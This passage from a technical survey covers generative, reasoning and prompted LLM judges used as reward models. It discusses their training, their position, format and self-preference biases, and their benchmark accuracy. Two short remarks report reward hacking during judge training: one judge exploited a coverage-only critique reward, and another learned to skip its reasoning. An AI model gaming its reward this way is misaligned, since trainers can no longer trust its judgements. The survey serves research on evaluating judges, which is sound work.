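Scores from 1 to 10 are coarse, and one set of principles may leave out something important. DeepSeek-GRM addresses both problems by judging the same responses repeatedly, in shuffled order, and adding up the scores. Suppose three judgements give the polished notice 7, 6 and 8, and the plain one 7, 8 and 8. The first and third judgements are ties, but the totals are 21 and 23. With 32 judgements the totals can range from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions. A scalar model returns the same number each time, so repetition doesn't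 improve its scores.

Some judgements will rest on poor principles, so the researchers also trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgement was correct. They then added up only the scores from the half it rated highest. In 2025, DeepSeek-GRM with 27 billion parameters averaged 69.9% with a single judgement, 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% with the 16 of those that the scalar model rated highest.

The principles contributed to this, since the single-judgement average fell to 67.5% without them. But telling a model to write its own principles isn't enough. In a preliminary test on pairs from the constraint benchmark IFEval, GPT-4o scored 56.0% without principles and 55.6% with principles it had written. Its score rose to 57.5% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts.

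### Reinforcement learning on the final choice

Reasoning models train on maths problems with known answers. Two papers from May 2025 used the same method to train judges, with a pair of responses as the problem and the preference label as the known answer.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the instruction, both responses and a prompt to classify the task first. If it is a reasoning task, such as maths or code, the model must solve the problem itself and then compare the responses with its own solution. Otherwise it must write a rubric for the instruction, weight each item, justify the weights, and compare the responses item by item. Either way, it ends by naming the better response. The lamp instruction would fall in the second group, so the model could list the four constraints in its rubric. The prompt doesn't require this, though, and a rubric of "clarity, tone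 and appeal" would also satisfy the format.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their general-purpose models on about 8,700 judgements with written-out reasoning from stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before applying reinforcement learning. They skipped the fine-tuning for versions built on models that had already learned to reason at length.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains its model, RRM, without worked judgements. It starts from Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and trains them on about 420,000 preference pairs. The prompt lists general criteria, including fidelity to the instruction, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and warns against favouring a response for its length or position. RRM must choose one of the two responses, with no ties.

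Both papers use the same reward, +1 if the final choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. One training step for the lamp pair, which has the label "B is better", would run as follows:

1. The reward model reads the instruction and both notices and writes several judgements, say four.
2. A program extracts the final choice from each judgement and compares it with the label.
3. GRPO turns the four rewards into training signals, as it does when it trains a policy model.
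4. The optimiser makes every token more likely in the judgements with a positive signal, and less likely in those with a negative one.

| Reason given in the judgement | Choice | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contains the word "affordable" | B | +1 | +0.58 |
| A has four sentences (it has three) | B | +1 | +0.58 |
| B is shorter | B | +1 | +0.58 |
| A is warmer and more engaging | A | −1 | −1.73 |

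The update has limits. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $\hat{A}$ is the signal for the whole judgement, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

With ε at 0.2, for example, raising a rewarded token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its starting version, which helps keep its output readable.

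*Reward Reasoning Model* compares only two responses at a time, so it finds the best of a larger group through a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 responses. When training needs a reward for every response, it compares each one with all the others and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

### Right choice, wrong reason

Two of the three judgements rewarded in the table did not deserve it. One miscounted the sentences, and the other relied on brevity, which was not requested. Both received the same +0.58 as the judgement that found the forbidden word, so the training step makes these errors more likely too.

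The problem arises because there are only two possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly half the time and guesses otherwise. Sound reasoning always gives the right choice and a guess is right half the time, so 75% of its judgements earn a reward, and a third of those are guesses. The same method works more cleanly in maths because lucky guesses are rarer. If the answer were a number between 1 and 1,000, they would make up only about 0.1% of the rewarded answers.

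In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. They took pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had explained their preferences in writing, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed in 44% of the correct choices made by a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, both prompted judges from 2025.

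These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it missed the human's main points, even if it made other points that were equally valid. The researchers checked their measure on only 49 hand-labelled critiques, and the Gemini version matched the labels on about 92% of them. Even so, the flaws are common enough to add a lot of noise to training.

#### Treating the reasoning as hidden

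Feng, He and colleagues (2025) change the training objective in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*. A preference label records which response won but not the reasoning behind the choice, so they treat the reasoning as a hidden variable and average over it.

Their model reads one response at a time, writes some reasoning $o$, and then faces a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the score, and the model doesn't have to generate the answer. Averaged over the reasoning that the model might write, the score is $s(y) = \mathbb{E}_o[p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o)]$, and the probability that the labelled winner is better becomes

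$$P = \frac{s(y_w)}{s(y_w) + s(y_l)}$$

The gradient of the loss, $-\log P$, is

$$-(1 - P)\big(\nabla \log s(y_w) - \nabla \log s(y_l)\big)$$

The factor $1 - P$ is the one that appears in an ordinary scalar model, where it gives misranked pairs a stronger pull. Each gradient of $\log s$ then splits into contributions from the sampled pieces of reasoning, in proportion to the probability of "Yes" that each one produced:

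$$\nabla \log s(y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i \big(\nabla \log p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o_i) + \nabla \log p(o_i \mid y)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o_i)}{\sum_j p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o_j)}$$

Suppose the model writes four pieces of reasoning about each notice. The resulting "Yes" probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for the plain notice, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the polished one. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so $P$ is 0.58 and the pair's weight is 0.42. For the polished notice, the reasoning that led to 0.1, perhaps because the model found the forbidden word, has a share of 0.05. The reasoning that led to 0.8 has a share of 0.40, so the formula pushes that reasoning down eight times as hard.

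With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base, this method reached 70.4% on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 85.4% on maths and 61.4% on instruction-following. A pairwise model that the researchers trained on the final choice with GRPO scored 64.7%, 53.7% and 52.2%. That baseline's maths score is close to chance, so its prompt or output format may have lowered it, which would exaggerate the gap. The weighting did matter, because without the factor $1 - P$, a model based on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 81.6% to 62.1% on maths.

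This approach gives graded credit to reasoning and makes better use of preference data, but the credit still comes from the label alone, with no check on whether the reasoning is true. The model gets as much credit for marking the polished notice down because it has four sentences as for marking it down because it contains the forbidden word.

#### Rewarding the critique itself

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba address that by adding a reward for the critique. A judgement in the wrong format gets −1, and a wrong choice gets 0. A right choice gets 1, plus a bonus of λ if the critique's main arguments overlap enough with those of the human critique. GPT-5 mini measures the overlap with F1, which penalises extra arguments as well as missing ones. Measuring only how many of the human's points the critique covered led to reward hacking.

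If a person had explained that the polished notice uses a forbidden word, and λ were 1, the four judgements in the table would receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, giving training signals of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The lucky judgements would no longer get reinforcement, and the one that found the real fault would get more than twice as much as before.

Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the combined reward and used it on pairs that had only labels. They kept updating this model as the judge's writing changed, because its accuracy otherwise declined during training. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus to any pair.

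In a 2026 test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the critique reward raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% for the model with this reward, but its seven scores average 63.4%. The judge's writing changed more noticeably than its accuracy. The judge trained only on outcomes often used words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the one trained with the critique reward used more words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" and had a much larger vocabulary.

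A single bonus says that a critique was good or bad but not where it went wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, use the human critiques to train two helpers that work only during training. One writes a list of points that a good critique of this pair should cover. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in each group, the critique's quality is

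$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

and a right choice earns $1 + \lambda q$. For the lamp pair, the list might say that A uses the forbidden word, that both notices have three sentences, and that both state the price. A critique that covers the word and the price but not the sentences gets 4/5, or 0.8. One that covers the price, miscounts the sentences and overlooks the word gets 2/5, or 0.4. A false statement therefore costs more than an omission.

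EnGRICH also uses the list when all the judgements of a pair are wrong, a case that normally gives GRPO no training signal. It shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked list, but not the correct answer, and prompts it to try again. If the new attempt is right, it replaces the failed one, and GRPO can learn from the group.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B as judges on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. They report gains over both outcome-only training and the Alibaba method on all seven benchmarks. The public reward models they list for reference differ in base model and data, so the results support the training method but don't show which judge is most accurate.

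### Looking twice

The Branch-and-Rethink model (BR-RM) addresses a different weakness. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng et al., 2025) found that an existing reasoning judge wrote a little about many criteria and examined none closely. BR-RM reads both responses and evaluates them in two turns.

In the first turn, the model picks a few criteria from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety, and briefly notes possible problems in each response. On RM-Bench, it picked 2.5 criteria on average. In the second turn, it rereads the responses in light of those problems and picks a winner. The prompt for this turn also sets priorities for each type of task, such as correctness before clarity when accuracy matters most.

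Training uses GRPO again. A correct choice in the right format earns 0, a wrong choice −10, and a judgement that breaks the format −100. Both turns receive the same reward. The heavy format penalty was necessary because without it the model learned to skip the reasoning and just give an answer, as one would expect when only the answer earns a reward.

Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score on the RMB benchmark by 3.7 points. Keeping two turns but not choosing criteria in the first lowered the score by up to 2.8 points. Adding more turns made the judge worse, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that it began to report errors that weren't there. Their criteria are broad, so for the lamp notices the first turn might choose adherence to the instruction as a criterion, but the model would still have to check each constraint.

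Writing out the reasoning before scoring makes each judgement slower. On two H100 GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter version took 9.5 seconds per judgement and the 14-billion-parameter version took 15.9 seconds. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds.

### Scores on the general benchmarks

Jiao and colleagues compare the families on three benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across a wide range of everyday requests. The table gives a selection of the 2025 results, as percentages. They call the middle group "generative", but most of the models in it are general language models with a judging prompt. The exception is Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained to judge.

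| Family | Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Scalar | Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Scalar | INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Generative | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Generative | Skywork-Critic 70B | 93.3 | 71.9 | 65.5 | 76.9 |
| Generative | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
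| Reasoning | DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 75.9 |
| Reasoning | RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek-distilled) | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| Reasoning | RRM 32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Reasoning | BR-RM 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning | BR-RM 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |

The reasoning judges have the best averages, but nearly all of their lead comes from RM-Bench. INF-ORM is still ahead on RewardBench, and on RMB the best reasoning model beats GPT-4o by less than a point. Much of the RM-Bench lead comes from maths and code, where a judge that can work out the answer itself has an obvious advantage. Chen and colleagues report 91.8% on maths and 74.1% on code for their 32-billion-parameter model, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%.

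Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models level off on tasks that need reasoning. Their table only weakly supports this, because its scalar models date from 2024 or earlier. It leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored higher on RM-Bench's hard cases than any judge in the table scored on the whole benchmark.

Accuracy also depends on model size. On the seven benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used in 2026, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 57.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model averaged 68.7%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 70.4%, close to the 71.8% of the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Small models may not reason well enough to benefit from writing out their reasoning before they score, although BR-RM did well with 8 billion parameters on a newer base model.

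RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB mostly test general quality, correctness and safety, and none has a category for obeying several constraints at once. A high score on them doesn't show that a judge will detect a forbidden word. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on Qwen 2.5 scored 85.2% on RewardBench in its own paper, but 52.2% when Feng and colleagues tested it on their instruction-following pairs.

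## Prompted LLM judges and how their verdicts become rankings

Developers control a prompted LLM judge through the wording of the prompt and the method that turns its output into scores. Changing either can shift the same model's accuracy by about ten points.

### What the prompt contains

A judging prompt contains a criterion, the required answer format, the original instruction and one or more responses. Many also list things to ignore. In the pairwise prompt from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), the judge must check every formatting requirement in turn, disregard the length and order of the responses, and answer A, B or C, where C means a tie. In the matching prompt for a single response, the judge must give a score from 1 to 7.

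A short pairwise prompt for the lamp notices might be:

> Here are an instruction and two responses, A and B. Decide which response follows the instruction better. Check each requirement separately. Do not favour a response for its style, length or position. Finish with one letter, A or B.

The instruction and the two notices would follow. A sound verdict would be: "Both notices have three sentences, state the price and keep a formal tone. Response A uses the forbidden word 'affordable'. B."

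There are three common formats:

| Format | What the judge reads | What it returns | Calls for eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One response | A score | 8 |
| Pairwise | Two responses | The better one, or a tie | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Listwise | All the responses | An order from best to worst | 1 |

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues compared all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among the $n$ responses to each instruction and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. They showed each pair to the judge once, with the two responses in random order. The random order stops a judge's preference for the first position from always helping the same response, but that preference can still decide individual verdicts.

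The simplest way to get a ranking is to count wins. Elo instead gives each response a rating $R$, chosen so that the probability of response $i$ beating response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program can start every response at 1,000 and update the ratings after each verdict:

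$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S - P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K$ at 32, when two responses rated 1,000 are compared, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. If every pair of responses has been compared once, fitting the ratings to all the verdicts together gives the same order as counting wins. Elo is more useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each response's opponents.

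Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle. For example, a judge comparing the two lamp notices, A and B, with the chatty Response D might prefer B to A because A uses the forbidden word, A to D because D omits the price, and D to B because D is friendlier. Each response then has one win, so counting wins gives a three-way tie. In a knockout, the response that sat out the first match would win.

Updating the ratings one verdict at a time, in that order, leaves B at 998.5, A at 1,000.7 and D at 1,000.8. These small differences come only from the order of the verdicts, but GRPO rescales rewards within a group, so it would turn them into signals of −1.4 for B and +0.7 each for A and D. The policy model would then learn to avoid B, the only notice that followed the instruction.

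Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 10.8% of samples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Llama 3 8B as the judge, and in 7.6% with the 70B version. For instruction-following, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six templates with limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranks whole models through tournaments, so that a ranking doesn't depend on comparisons with one fixed opponent.

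A sorting algorithm needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that researchers have tried both. Merge sort, for example, can order eight responses with at most 17 comparisons. However, it skips pairs by assuming the verdicts are consistent, so it can miss a cycle.

### Getting a graded score

A pointwise judge writes one number, but it has a probability for every number it could have written. Suppose it judges the lamp notices on a scale from 1 to 9, with these invented probabilities:

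| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 6.55 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 7.20 |

If the judge always writes its most likely score, both notices get 7 and the program can't rank them. If it samples one score for each, B scores higher 56% of the time, they tie 31% of the time, and A scores higher 13% of the time. Averaging many samples reduces this noise. With 16 samples per notice, the expected gap of 0.65 is about 2.5 times its standard error, but that takes 32 calls. The program can instead multiply each score by its token probability and add the results, which gives the exact mean from one call per notice.

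The mean retains information that the most likely score discards, such as the judge's higher probability of giving B an 8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chat responses that people have compared. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For pointwise scores on RewardBench without written reasoning, it raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

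Ties explain most of the gap. The two responses' most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. On those pairs, the mean score picked the better response 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. Even when the judges could choose from 99 scores, the most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs with GPT-4o and 24% with Llama.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, October 2026) also found that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually did better than a single decoded score. The best range of scores varied between judges and datasets, so developers have to test which range works best for theirs.

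Token probabilities are not always available, and they are less useful after the judge has written out its reasoning, because by then most of the probability is usually on one score. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 10% of the scale to 4%. Sampling several complete judgements, as DeepSeek-GRM does, can recover some of the variation.

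### Polished responses that disobey

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the first benchmark built on polished responses that disobey the instruction. It contains 419 pairs of responses. In the 319 adversarial pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it but tends to look better.

For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the first but asked for something different. The winning response was a weak model's answer to the first instruction, and the losing response was a better writer's answer to the second. In the lamp example, a plain notice for the lamp would be paired with an elegant advertisement for a different product. The researchers then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based judges,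 discarded the pairs for which most verdicts were correct, and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs.

The 2023 scores are out of date. The later scores come from Wen and colleagues, who used a different pairwise prompt, and most of the models they tested now have newer versions too.

| Judge | Year of test | Accuracy on adversarial pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
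| GPT-4, plain prompt | 2023 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 2023 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2026 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2026 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 88.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 2026 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 88.7 |

In 2023, two scalar reward models scored only 31% and 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They consistently preferred the attractive response.

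Adding a few general rules to GPT-4's prompt, such as to judge first whether a response honestly executes the instruction, raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%. With the best prompt, GPT-4 also wrote criteria for the particular instruction and its own reference answer before comparing the responses.

Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar close to saturated, but judges may still miss some broken constraints. Many of LLMBar's losing responses answer a different request altogether, which is probably easier to spot than a single forbidden word in a notice that otherwise follows the instructions.

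#### Formatting and length

Judges also favour attractive formatting when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses that differed only in whether they used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text). Other pairs compared a response with a longer version that elaborated but added no new facts. In this table, +1 means that the judge always chose the formatted or longer response, and −1 that it always chose the other.

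| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Readers might find markdown clearer, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, although it comes from a small sample.

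Studies disagree on whether LLM judges favour longer responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (at most about 0.01). Their judges included the Gemini and Llama models that favoured padding in Soumik's test. However, MT-Bench responses also differ in quality, which could hide a preference for length. Soumik's pairs isolate padding more directly, but there were only 50 of them and one model wrote all the padding. It is too early to conclude that judges have stopped rewarding length.

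### The order of the responses

Some pairwise verdicts change when the responses swap places. This can be measured by the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the winner changes, or by position bias, which is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%.

A judge can often flip its verdict when the two responses swap places, yet favour neither position overall. Suppose it judges 100 pairs in both orders and 20 verdicts flip. If it chose the first response both times in all 20 pairs, the first position wins 120 of the 200 calls, or 60%, which is a bias of 10 points. If half the flips favour the first position and half the second, each position wins 100 calls and the bias is zero, although the verdict still depended on the order in 20 pairs.

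Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4 points, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3. The median flip rate, measured for 16 judges, was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark that tests correctness. Llama 3.3 70B had a flip rate of 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench.

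Judging a pair again in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias but almost always gave the same verdict on these repeats.

The bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on summaries from SummEval. Among the pairs that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged inconsistently, it favoured the second position in 794 and the first in one. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 4 points for the same model on MT-Bench.

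According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order of the responses affects the verdict most when they are close in quality. This is common in GRPO, because one policy model writes the whole group. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of JudgeBench pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47–51% of pairs whose verdicts flipped, about the same as guessing.

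#### What swapping the order recovers

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts disagree. In Soumik's tests, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right answer. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where every pair has a winner and a tie counts as wrong, because some of the doubtful verdicts it replaced with ties had been correct. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 73.4% to 62.3%.

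Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner works better than choosing a winner in each order separately. If the judge gives the plain lamp notice a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the separate verdicts contradict each other. The average is 65%, so the plain notice wins. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, letting the judge reason in writing and declare a tie. Averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

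If token probabilities aren't available, a judge that contradicts itself when the two responses are swapped can read both of its analyses and make a final decision. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in 2023, agreement between the two orders on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 87.6% to 96.0%, and accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.1%. But GPT-4 was about as accurate, at 80.8%, when it followed the same rules and gave its verdict without any analysis.

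A ranking built from many comparisons can also include the order effect in its formula. *DIAL* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can do this. In its simplest form, with response $i$ shown first, the probability becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j + \gamma)$$

Here γ is the advantage of the first position, estimated from the data. Including it can correct a consistent preference for one position, but not flips that go in both directions.

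All these methods except the last need two calls for every pair. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a simple linear model predicted flips from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. A developer with access to those activations could make the second call only for doubtful pairs.

### Preference for the judge's own style

Judges often rate their own responses highly, but not necessarily because of bias. A strong model's responses may deserve high scores, and a judge that does poorly on a question may overrate any wrong answer to it, including its own.

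*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability. It counts only the excess as self-preference. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an analysis that accounted for judge uncertainty attributed roughly 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's difficulty with hard questions.

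The remaining self-preference may be partly due to style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, so using a different model as the judge may not remove the effect.

Self-preference matters most when the responses come from different models, as in many preference datasets. In best-of-N and GRPO, a single model usually writes all the candidates, so any boost they share cancels out when they are compared. A judge's preference for a particular style could still influence training, because the candidates closest to that style would score higher.

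### Pairwise or pointwise?

Tripathi and colleagues tested how much style affects pairwise and pointwise judging. They recorded a judge's preference between two MT-Bench responses, then rewrote the loser to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten response beat the other in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging, but only 9% with pointwise scores. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

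A judge that gave every response the same score would also resist this manipulation, so the researchers ran a second test with known right answers. They wrote instructions with three formatting requirements each and used programs to check whether the responses met them. When a response broke one or two requirements but sounded assertive, the pairwise accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell sharply, while their pointwise accuracy held steady. Pairwise accuracy fell even though the prompt restricted the judge to the formatting requirements.

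When both responses met every requirement, the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, while pointwise scores were equal in 85–93%. A direct comparison draws attention to any difference, and two responses that meet every requirement may differ only in style.

*Who can we trust?* describes pairwise judging as more stable than absolute scoring and closer to human judgement. This is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' results, because people's preferences depend partly on style, which usually has no bearing on whether a response follows an instruction.

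Whether a judge is more accurate when comparing two responses (pairwise) or scoring each one separately (pointwise) depends on the model. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench with pairwise comparisons (90.5%) than with pointwise scores (88.0%). Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with pointwise scores (79.3%) than in its best pairwise result (74.2%). A smaller model may struggle to keep track of two responses at once.

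With listwise judging, GPT-4o ranked all six MT-Bench responses to a prompt in just one call and ordered about 86% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% from pointwise scores. But this direct ranking was more sensitive to the order of the responses than the other listwise methods.

Pointwise judging scores one response at a time, so the order of responses can't bias it, but its prompt still lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the order of that list as another source of position bias. As a remedy, it tests having the judge score the same response several times, rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. The extra calls reduce pointwise judging's efficiency advantage.

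## How accurately the three designs rank whole responses

Two benchmarks test how well judges rank whole responses from only the instruction and the responses, with no checklist. In *RewardBench 2*, the judge must find the one response in four that obeys a constraint, and a small scalar model had the best published score in 2025. In *IF-RewardBench*, the judge must order about seven responses, and large prompted judges lead by a wide margin. The lead changed mostly because newer and larger judges became available. At similar sizes, prompted judges have no consistent advantage over scalar models.

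### RewardBench 2: one obedient response in four

The precise instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2* has 160 items. Malik and colleagues took requests that people had typed into a chatbot and added one constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". Five strong models from 2024 wrote responses, and a program checked whether each response obeyed the constraint. Every item has one response that passes and three that fail.

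The researchers dropped constraints that made no sense for the request, such as a rule for naming variables in a question unrelated to code. They also dropped constraints so strict that obeying them spoiled the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

A judge scores a point for ranking the passing response first out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues tested each prompted judge twice, once by having it rate every response from 1 to 10 and once by having it pick the best of the four in a single prompt, and reported the better result. When ratings tied, they split the point. The table shows some of the 2025 scores, including two for OpenAI models that *VERA* (2026) lists.

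| Judge | Design | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 57.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 45.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 41.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 39.7 |
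| QRM 27B | Scalar | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 33.1 |

(Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% here, but 18 of the 21 models in their main results table score higher.)

Neither scalar models nor prompted judges have a clear lead in this table. Skywork beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by only seven of the 160 items, which could easily be chance because a score near 66% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. It beats Claude Opus 4 by 39 items, which is too many to be chance. Scores also differ much more within each design than between the best scalar model and the best prompted judge.

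GPT-4o also labelled the Tulu pairs used to train scalar models. It scored only eight points above guessing on this test, so its labels were probably often wrong where two responses differed only in a constraint. Even so, a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on those pairs alone scored 45.0%, well above GPT-4o. Random errors partly cancel out over many training pairs, which may explain why the model outscored GPT-4o.

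### Newer scores on the same test

Wen and colleagues ran 15 judges on the same 160 items in 2026. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4%, GPT-5-mini 71.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68.1%. The best Skywork model scored 64.4%, with three fewer correct items than in the 2025 run. Prompted judges had therefore taken the lead on this benchmark too, although only Gemini's lead over Skywork is clearly larger than the sampling error.

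Lail and Markham (2026) report much lower scores for some newer models in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used the original rating prompt from *RewardBench 2*, switched off built-in reasoning, and counted a tie for first place as wrong. They also tried averaging eight ratings of each response, and adding a sentence telling the judge to focus on whether the response met every explicit constraint.

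| Judge | One rating (%) | Average of eight (%) | Average of eight, with added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.1 | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 40.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 64.4 | 68.1 |

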